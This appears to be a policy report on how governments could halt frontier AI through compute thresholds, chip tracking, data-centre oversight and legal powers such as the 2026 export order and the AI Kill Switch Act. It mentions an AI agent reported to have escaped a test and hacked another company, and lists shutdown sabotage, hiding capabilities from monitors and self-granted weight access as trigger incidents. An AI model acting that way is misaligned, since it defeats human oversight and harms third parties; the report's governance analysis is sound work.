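# Building the means to halt frontier AI: legal powers, chip tracking and data-centre oversight

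## What a halt would stop, and why chips are the point of control

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, including those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A handful of companies build these models, using data centres that cost billions of dollars. Some researchers want governments to prepare for an emergency by developing the means to stop that work, or to stop a single dangerous system. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) give four reasons a government might want to do so: people could lose control of AI systems that pursue unintended goals, malicious users could use AI to make bioweapons or attack infrastructure, an arms race could end in war, and a few people could gain extreme power. They concede that the measures would greatly expand governments' authority over AI.

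Most such plans work through computing hardware, and the reasons start with how a company makes and runs a model.

### Making and running a model

A large AI model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a recipe for combining them with an input, such as a question, to produce an output. Training is the search for good weights. The developer starts with random numbers and feeds the model a huge body of text, which it has to predict piece by piece. After each batch, the computers adjust the weights slightly to improve the next predictions. They repeat this for weeks or months, on many thousands of chips at once.

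Researchers measure training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that publishes much of the public data on AI hardware, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers seldom disclose the figure, so larger runs have probably gone unrecorded. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

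A freshly trained model only continues text. Developers then make it useful through post-training, in which they refine it with example answers, human ratings and, increasingly, maths and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. This stage has become more important. Epoch AI found that progress on its index of AI capabilities sped up by 90% in April 2024, around the time developers began to put more effort into training on such problems.

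Inference means running the finished model. Every chatbot reply and every step an AI agent takes is inference. Running one copy of a model takes far fewer chips than training it did, but serving a billion users takes many. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference and the other half to research and training. In 2024, most of the research and training compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A ban on large training runs alone would therefore leave most of a developer's chips in use.

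All of this work runs on AI chips, processors that do enormous numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100, which sold for about $34,000 on its release in 2022, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Analysts convert other chips into "H100-equivalents". Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does this by dividing a chip's top speed at 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, so one Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3. The measure is based on chips' specifications, and real performance also depends on memory and on the links between chips. An AI data centre is a building, or a group of neighbouring buildings, that houses such chips and the power supply, cooling and networking they need.

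### Halt, emergency shutdown and slowdown

A halt is a general stop to a class of AI activity, lasting months or years. For instance, a government might forbid every training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, a limit known as a compute threshold.

An emergency shutdown stops one identified system or facility within hours or days. The target might be a model that criminals are using to attack hospitals, or a data centre where an AI agent has started copying itself to other machines.

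A slowdown limits the pace of development without stopping it. With training compute growing fivefold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months. If a rule limited compute to doubling each year, the same increase would take 40 months.

Which of these a government needs depends on whether the dangerous model already exists. If nobody has built it yet, a limit on training may be enough. Barnett and colleagues point out that once the model exists, limits on training matter much less and the government has to control inference, which can happen in many more places. Post-training is similarly hard to control, because anyone who has the weights can refine them further, often with modest hardware.

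### The supply chain

Making the most advanced chips requires extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuit features smaller than a virus onto silicon. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes these machines. Each is about the size of a school bus and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. One chipmaker, TSMC, uses them to produce nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, though it is investing in fabs (chip manufacturing plants) in Arizona, Japan and Germany.

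An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is fast, expensive and made almost entirely by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC joins this memory to the processor in a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that four American chip designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD) took nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory and 80–85% of TSMC's packaging capacity in the second half of 2025. It estimates that they took only about 11% of advanced logic wafers, the silicon discs that carry the processors, because phones and PCs use those too. An authority that wanted to watch or restrict AI chips without disturbing the phone industry would therefore do better to focus on memory and packaging than on wafers.

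Nvidia designed about half of all AI chips sold by the end of 2025, and these provided over 66% of the total computing capacity. Google was second. Huawei is the main designer that does not depend on TSMC to make its chips. US export controls restricted its access to TSMC, and it now uses a separate manufacturing chain. However, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4% of Nvidia's, measured in compute.

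The next stage of the supply chain is less concentrated. Designers often sell to server assemblers, a larger and more varied group that includes Foxconn, Quanta, Dell and Supermicro. These firms build the chips into racks and sell them on. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that a designer may record a sale when the assembler takes delivery. The designer's books therefore do not always show who ends up running the chip.

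Ownership of AI compute is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Customs and production data in Epoch AI's *AI chips* suggest that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

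### Converting chips into FLOP

One formula links a stock of chips to the size of the training run it can support:

total FLOP = number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Nvidia rates the H100 chip at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 16-bit arithmetic, but chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. The share of the rated speed that a real job achieves is called utilisation. At 40% utilisation, a plausible figure for a large run, one H100 delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Over a hundred days (8.64 million seconds), that comes to about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore need about 29,000 chips for a hundred days, and a run the size of Grok 4's would need about 145,000.

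A developer can use fewer chips by training for longer. With 10,000 chips, the 10²⁶ FLOP run takes about 290 days instead of 100. A developer can also use less precise numbers. As a rough rule, halving the number of bits doubles a chip's speed, so training in 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic takes about half as many chips. A developer could easily get round a legal limit on the number of chips alone by running them for longer, which is one reason to set limits in total FLOP.

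### How much computing power exists

Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Perhaps 12 to 16 million of these were installed and running, since new chips take months to go into service. The 29,000-chip run above would use about one 700th of the total sold.

In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put that total's growth at 2.6-fold in a year. If that pace held throughout 2026, the total would pass 50 million H100-equivalents at about the end of the year. In the third quarter alone, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in TPUs. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, Epoch AI finds, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

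Epoch AI also estimates the size of individual data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. These were the largest by computing power in late November 2026. The last column uses the formula above and assumes that a whole site works on a single run at 40% utilisation.

| Data centre | Owner | Power for computing (MW) | H100-equivalents | Days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
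| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 2.0 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 | 2.8 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 | 3.5 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 3.8 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 3.8 |

Operators usually divide a site among many jobs, so real runs take longer. The estimates are also approximate and go out of date quickly. About 80% of the power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW, behind New Carlisle. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Microsoft is building a site in Wisconsin that should reach 2,263 MW in 2028. The Chinese site that Epoch AI has examined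 most closely, Huawei's in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

### Why plans start from compute

Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues set out what became the standard argument for governing AI through chips in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* in February 2024. Large concentrations of chips are detectable because they fill big buildings and draw a great deal of electricity. Suppliers can exclude particular users by refusing to sell them chips. Both the chips and the operations they perform can be counted. Few companies make the chips, so governments can apply a rule at a small number of places.

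The other ingredients of AI lack most of these properties. Much of the training text comes from the public internet. Researchers can publish a new training method or take it to another company. A model's weights are a file, so anyone who steals or downloads a copy can make more, and deleting the original leaves those copies intact.

*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a large data centre's power supply would be hard to hide. Even if the chips were inside a mountain, the transmission lines would be visible. On-site diesel generators would avoid the lines, but by the supplement's rough estimate 200,000 chips would then need 20 tank trucks of fuel every day. The supplement presents its proposals as first drafts, and it says states can probably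 find every relevant data centre as long as training a cutting-edge model still takes more than 100,000 chips.

That condition may not last, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result. If a developer learns to get from 10²⁵ FLOP what used to take 10²⁶, the job needs only 2,900 H100s for 100 days. At about 1,000 watts a chip, doubled to cover servers and cooling, they would draw around 6 MW. Epoch AI's tracker generally leaves out American sites planned for less than about 100 MW, and even the original 29,000 chips would draw only about 60 MW. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the tracker covered an estimated 44% of global AI compute in September 2026. Governments should be able to cover more, because they can demand records that outside researchers cannot, but smuggled chips would be missing even from honestly kept records.

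For this reason Barnett and colleagues think it may also be necessary to restrict research on algorithms. The measures they list as possible include tracking key researchers and monitoring their computers, which is much more intrusive than counting chips. According to the supplement, legal penalties for dangerous research would deter almost all potential researchers. It estimates that the people with the right skills number in the hundreds or low thousands, but says conservative estimates could be far higher.

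A second difficulty is that AI chips have many uses besides frontier AI. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped frontier developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest supports uses such as social-media recommendations, image generation and biology research. A government that could switch chips off but couldn't tell what they were being used for would have to choose between stopping these other uses too and stopping too little frontier AI.

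Any kind of stop therefore needs authority, knowledge, checking and execution. To shut down one of OpenAI's models, for example, the government needs legal authority over Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as well as OpenAI, because OpenAI rents its chips from them. Officials have to know which data centres hold copies of the weights, and be able to check that the chips left running are not serving the same model under another name. Staff at each site then have to carry out the shutdown, preferably using a procedure they have rehearsed.

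## Setting the scope: which activities, and how much computing

Before it drafts a law or counts chips, a government has to decide what it wants to be able to stop. That decision largely determines how many organisations an order must reach and what the public loses while the order is in force.

### Four possible targets

The narrowest target is a single misused or runaway system, which would call for an emergency shutdown. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, a proposal by the campaign group ControlAI, describes a scenario in which an engineer notices such a system at another company and needs hours or days to reach the right people. ControlAI wants companies and governments to have shutdown procedures ready. The order would go to the developer and every cloud company hosting the model, and it would have to take effect within hours because the harm would already have begun. Customers would lose one product,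 and most could switch to a competitor's.

A ban on new training above a threshold leaves existing chatbots and agents running, so the public gives up only their successors. The order has to reach the developers that train at the largest scale and the operators of their data centres, and how quickly it must reach them depends on the runs in progress. In a 100-day run, a week's delay lets the developer complete another 7% of the training. However, a site as large as Colossus 2 could in principle finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in two days, so a government can't count on having a week.

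A wider ban would also cover post-training and AI-run research, in which AI agents design and test better AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts fine-tuning, a common form of post-training, at typically less than 1% of the compute of the original training. A cluster that trained a model for 100 days could therefore fine-tune it in about a day, so an order to stop would have to arrive within a day or so. The order would have to reach the developers' research teams and the many outside companies that adapt models for their own products. Chatbots would keep running, but developers could not improve them or, unless the rule made an exception, train out newly discovered faults.

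The broadest order would stop most inference. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that the weights of the largest downloadable models take up about a terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold such a model. If a dangerous model were already circulating, the order would have to reach almost everyone with a dozen or so AI chips, within hours or days. It would also shut down chatbots, coding assistants and customer-service systems. A government could exempt approved models, but would then have to check which models each set of chips was running.

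Barnett puts prevention first because nobody yet knows how a developer could prove to a rival government that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model. Barnett would also prevent the training of models that can automate AI research, because such models could improve algorithms quickly through inference alone, without a large training run that could be forbidden.

### How a compute threshold works

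Developers can estimate a training run's total FLOP before they start, so they know whether it would cross a compute threshold. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 10 billion weights trained on a trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²² FLOP.

Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that the amount of computing used to train a model is the best measure for picking out models that deserve attention. It costs little to calculate, a cloud company can check it without seeing the developer's code, and it spares small developers, who can't afford large training runs. Rules such as the EU's AI Act already use it to decide which developers have extra duties.

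But compute measures the effort that went into a model and is only indirectly connected to danger. More training compute predictably reduces a model's prediction errors. Models with fewer errors tend to have more abilities, which give people more ways to do harm. Still, a large model may be harmless, and a small one may be dangerous if it was trained on the wrong data. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend using compute as a first filter, then examining models more closely to decide what developers must do. They accept precautionary measures based on compute alone, provided that regulators can lift them if they prove unnecessary. A halt is a precaution of this kind, though far more restrictive than the reporting and testing duties they mainly discuss.

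A capability threshold applies when a model can do some specified thing, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each use such thresholds in their safety frameworks to trigger stronger security. These thresholds can cover a small model that is dangerous and exempt a large one that is harmless. They also don't go out of date when training becomes more efficient.

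A model has to be trained before anyone can test it, so a halt that waits for a failed test may come after the dangerous weights exist. The tests also miss important abilities, and Barnett warns that nobody can reliably tell in advance what a new model will be able to do. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that some researchers favour compute thresholds, some oppose them as poor proxies, and others would use them only alongside closer measures of risk. It suggests studying thresholds that combine compute with test results. In a halt, a government could use tests on existing models to decide when to act and a compute limit to determine which runs inspectors should stop.

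The rule also has to define which compute counts. In May 2024, Heim and Koessler proposed counting only the main training run, because post-training usually added only about 1% more compute and developers repeat it many times. Developers have since put much more effort into post-training, and a halt that excluded it would leave them an obvious way to keep improving their models.

### How low to set the limit

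*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four would ban training above a set limit, and those limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. At the 40% utilisation used earlier, the smallest cluster that inspectors have to find is a thousand times larger under the highest limit than under the lowest.

| Limit (FLOP) | H100s needed for a 100-day run | Approximate power | Most sites of this size that existing chips could fill |
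|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 580 MW | 70 |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 58 MW | 700 |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 5.8 MW | 7,000 |
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.6 MW | 70,000 |

The last column gives the maximum number of clusters, found by dividing the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 by the number of chips in each cluster. If sales have kept up their pace, the stock is now about 50 million and these maximums are two and a half times as high. The true numbers are much lower, because owners put most of their chips in large sites.

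For a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, the list of sites to watch might look like a longer version of Epoch AI's catalogue of 99 large AI data centres, which average about 160 MW of computing equipment each. At 10²⁵, AI sites would be harder to identify, because a cluster of that size draws no more power than a modest ordinary data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an estimate of about 500 data centres above 10 MW worldwide and puts the number above 5 MW in the hundreds or thousands. Most of these contain no AI chips, and inspectors would have to rule each of those out, including some that run governments' classified networks. At 10²⁴, the cluster is only 36 standard eight-chip servers.

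A developer can also use fewer chips for longer, so a limit on training needs a second limit, on the size of cluster that can go unregistered. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), combines a ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP with registration of every cluster larger than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about five years to reach that threshold, or two and a half with 8-bit arithmetic. A rule that strict reaches well beyond the AI industry. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that checking the use of tens of AI chips would also mean checking that nobody had secretly assembled 100 high-end gaming processors.

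Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. Their limit is below the training compute of DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴), both of which anyone can download. People could keep using these models, but nobody could train a similar one from scratch. A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would have stopped no known training run, since the largest used half that much. ControlAI says a cap on compute would leave 99% of AI development untouched, but that share depends on the cap, for which it gives no figure.

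### Why a fixed limit weakens

The faster developers improve their algorithms and training data, the faster a fixed limit weakens. If efficiency triples every year, the same compute does 27 times as much after three years. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would then allow models that need 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train today, which is more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

Scher and colleagues assume that a given amount of compute can do three times as much each year, but that rate is probably too low. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% chance that the rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. At tenfold a year, the same compute does 1,000 times as much after three years.

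This differs from the fall in the price of AI. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell five- to tenfold a year. Part of that fall came from cheaper hardware and competition between suppliers, neither of which weakens a limit counted in FLOP. Excluding both, the fall was about threefold a year, and that figure is for running models, not training them.

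Other estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a gain of only 1.6-fold a year, but it holds training data and model size fixed, and so leaves out improvements that a developer under a limit could still use. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. That rate matters most if the aim is to prevent copies of an existing model.

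| Gain per year | Source | What the same compute does after three years | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP does what 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4's total) does now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | Gundlach | 4 times as much | 13 |
| 3× | Used by Scher and colleagues | 27 times | 5.7 |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | 1,000 times | 2.7 |
| 60× | MIRI, for catching up | 216,000 times | 1.5 |

The evidence for all of these rates is limited, since developers seldom publish their training compute and the statistical methods rely on many assumptions. The rates may also overstate how quickly small runs become more efficient. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that much of the measured gain depends on scale. In its experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this pattern holds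 at larger scales, a limit that keeps runs small would also deny developers much of the gain. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, one-millionth of the strictest limit in the table of thresholds.

The simplest response is to lower the limit over time. If the computing needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, keeping that capability out of reach means cutting the limit from 10²⁴ operations to 10²³ after one year, which 29 H100s could reach in 100 days, and to 10²² after two, which three could reach in the same time. If it falls threefold a year, the limit gets down to three chips in about four years. Either way, inspectors would eventually have to check ordinary computers, and Barnett expects limits based on compute to fail at about that point. Regulators may also have reasons to raise a limit. As Heim and Koessler note, cheaper computing brings more small developers under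 the same rule, and experience may show that the models it covers pose little risk.

The alternative is to slow the improvement itself by restricting research. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt lasting years can't work without this. They worry about sudden jumps as well as the steady trend. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. A new approach to AI might need far less compute still. Their draft would ban research that advances general AI or undermines inspection, but allow specialised work such as self-driving cars.

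They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. There may be tens of thousands of researchers to track, and some could move to countries that refuse to take part. AI agents that do research would make tracking people much less useful. Epoch AI's analysis also suggests that much of the gain comes from better training data, which a ban confined to algorithms would miss. Extending the ban to data improvement would affect many ordinary software companies.

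### Training spread over many sites

A limit on total FLOP still applies if a developer splits a training run across several sites, but inspectors may not notice the run. Large companies can link their own data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres. Each site would still be enormous, so splitting a run this way does little to hide it.

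Groups of small operators can also pool chips over the internet. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the largest such runs used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest conventional ones, but were growing about 20-fold a year, against fivefold at the frontier. Epoch AI doubts that they will catch up this decade, mainly because their organisers would struggle to gather enough chips. That is much more reassuring for a high threshold than for a low one, because the largest of these runs had already used up to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, just under a limit of 10²⁴.

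Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes that determined developers could pass every current or proposed threshold this way, at higher cost. The paper recommends a chip registry, registration of clusters by memory as well as speed, and whistleblower programmes. These measures burden many more chip owners, and a registry can't include chips whose owners never declared them.

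### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, so people can run these "open-weight" models on their own chips. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's capability index. *How far behind are open models?* estimates the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private figure may be more accurate, because developers can't train their models on questions they haven't seen.

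If a halt began tomorrow, people everywhere would already have copies of models about as good as the frontier was four to ten months earlier. They could also improve these models by fine-tuning, which a ban on large training runs would not cover. DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Fine-tuning it with 1% of that compute would take about two months on 16 H100s.

Governments could restrict the release of weights for models above some level of compute or capability. Barnett argues that a government which allows the release of even one catastrophically dangerous model may permanently lose the option of restraint. But businesses increasingly depend on open weights. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported a surge in their use, with one technology chief saying they can cost up to 50 times less for routine work. Companies that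 run their own copies also don't depend on a single supplier. Because Chinese developers publish many of the leading open-weight models, an American ban on release would not keep such models off the internet. Even a worldwide ban would affect only models not yet published.

### Capability gained by running a model for longer

Developers can also get more out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer, having it try a problem many times, or giving it tools and a memory. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in a single attempt, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it can make many. Neither a limit on training compute nor the thresholds now in law count those attempts. But long reasoning and repeated attempts also use a lot of compute, so Barnett thinks dangerous amounts of inference might be possible only on large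 clusters that inspectors already watch.

The direct response is to regulate inference too. Ansari assessed 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting it and found that 15 use technology already in commercial use. Cloud companies could, for example, check customers' identities and keep records, as some proposals would have them do for large training jobs. But they would face huge numbers of small, automated requests instead of a few big customers, and records of individual queries intrude on users' privacy much more than records of training runs. The methods also work best on companies that cooperate. Ansari rated none of the 20 as adequate against a capable state running its own models, and anyone who fine-tunes an open-weight model can remove the controls built into it.

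## Writing the legal power to order a stop

Once a government knows what it wants to be able to stop, it needs a law that lets an official order it. Legislators are unlikely to pass one in the hours or days that an emergency allows, so they have to settle these points beforehand:

- who gives the order, and whom that person must consult first
- what must have happened, or be about to happen, and how strong the evidence must be
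- which companies the order binds, and whether these include cloud companies as well as developers
- which actions the official can order, from slowing a model down to stopping a training run
- how quickly the company must obey
- how long the order lasts, and what it takes to renew it
- how the company can appeal, and whether it must obey in the meantime
- what the penalty is for refusing

The choices made in drafting a stop power affect one another. An official who can act on weak evidence can act early but will make more mistakes, so a quick appeal and a short expiry date matter more. A precise trigger is easier to defend in court, but it may not cover an accident that nobody foresaw. The United States has no law that settles these points for AI. When its government wanted to stop two models in June 2026, it used an export law.

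### The export-control order of June 2026

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, its two most powerful models. The requirement applied both inside the United States and abroad, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times.

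Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone, leaving its older models available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the shutdown as recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation for cases where an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Under that regulation, the Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once,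 without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never to cut off every foreign user of a product.

The legal basis was doubtful. Export law restricts the "release" of technology, which normally means handing over something like source code. A customer who asks Fable a question receives only the answer, not the weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes the department's own 2016 explanation that potential access to a technology is not a release. Mayer Brown adds that three of the department's advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, treat remote use of cloud software as outside export law. In January 2026 the House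 of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked that power.

The department could reply that rivals can copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers (distillation). The Harvard Law Review article compares this with ordinary software. A programmer can, with effort, work out the source code from a finished program, yet the regulations do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests another argument, that answers useful for a cyberattack might themselves count as controlled technology. But that would justify blocking only those answers. To justify blocking all access, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters did not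 work.

The two sides disagreed about that. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find.

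The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners, and Fortune (2026) quoted Lutnick as writing that work with the company had "yielded significant progress". It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, in return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after the letter. The Next Web (2026) reported that an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, had sued to overturn the order a week before the government lifted it.

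The order took effect within hours, as fast as an emergency shutdown needs to be, but that was partly luck. Anthropic obeyed at once, and it could not tell foreign users from American ones. If it could have checked nationality, Americans could have kept using both models. Export law also gives the government no obvious way to stop an American company from training a model with American staff in its own data centre, so it would be a poor basis for a halt.

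### Other existing powers

After declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat, the president can use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The Act reaches further than export law in some ways. For instance, the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud services. A president could probably use it to cut off customers in a hostile country. But Congress excluded "informational materials" from the Act, and the Harvard Law Review article suggests that a model and its answers might qualify. The Act is also of little use against an American company that trains a model for itself, because there may be no foreign interest to block.

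The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence and make companies put defence contracts first. A president might try to use it to claim a cloud company's chips for government work, which would leave fewer for a training run. But Congress wrote the Act to get things produced, so an order whose only purpose was to leave chips idle would require a very broad reading of it.

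*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that if companies do not act voluntarily, a court order is the realistic way to get a shutdown, and that cutting grid power is at best a weak backstop. Under the federal rules of civil procedure, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order without first hearing the other side. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period. It binds the company and anyone who knows of the order and acts together with the company, which could include a cloud host.

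A judge can't stop something merely because it is dangerous. The government has to show that it is likely to win a case under an existing law, and no federal law forbids training or running a dangerous model. The government would have a much better case once a system had broken the law, for example by hacking another company.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. Earlier that month, an AI agent built on OpenAI's models had escaped from an internal test and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that OpenAI disclosed its part two days before the bill was introduced. The bill's text, however, carries a drafting date of 13 July. The sponsors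 also had in mind events in June, when the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's models, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

A company is covered only if it meets both a compute test and a revenue test. Under the compute test, developing the AI system must have taken computing power worth more than $100 million at current American cloud prices. Under the revenue test, the company must operate such a system (or a product containing one), offer it to others, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. This exempts a company with a small but lucrative model, as well as one that has spent billions training a model it has not yet sold.

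If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, $100 million buys 40 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, that comes to about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly a ninth of the estimate for Grok 4. Because the test is in dollars, the amount of computing it allows rises as chips get cheaper, even though better algorithms are a reason to lower that amount over time. If the rental price halved, developers could use 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP before the law applied.

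The revenue test may also leave a gap for new models. The bill does not specify whether a new model counts as the same "technology" as its predecessor. If each model counts as a separate system, the developer of a model first sold in March would escape the law until the following January, because the model earned nothing the year before. The Homeland Security Secretary could close the gap when updating both definitions, which the bill requires within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The Secretary would act through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

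**What triggers an order.** The Secretary must first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
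- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions or getting access to its own weights without permission.

Only the second kind requires any harm. Incidents during structured testing do not count.

Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems behind the June order and the July incident, but it is doubtful that the text covers either. Broadband Breakfast points out that the July breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased OpenAI model. The government could argue that an agent attacking another company has left the "controlled environment" that the bill's definition of testing requires. The worry in June was that people could get round Fable's safeguards and use it for hacking. A model that follows a criminal's instructions has not obviously sabotaged, concealed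 or escaped anything, so the Secretary might have to wait until the harm reached 10 deaths or $100 million in damage.

**What the Secretary can order.** Covered companies must always be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. In an emergency, the Secretary can order any of these, or another action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. When writing the rules, the Secretary must also consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing the system, giving it fewer chips, disabling a capability, or moving customers to an earlier version.

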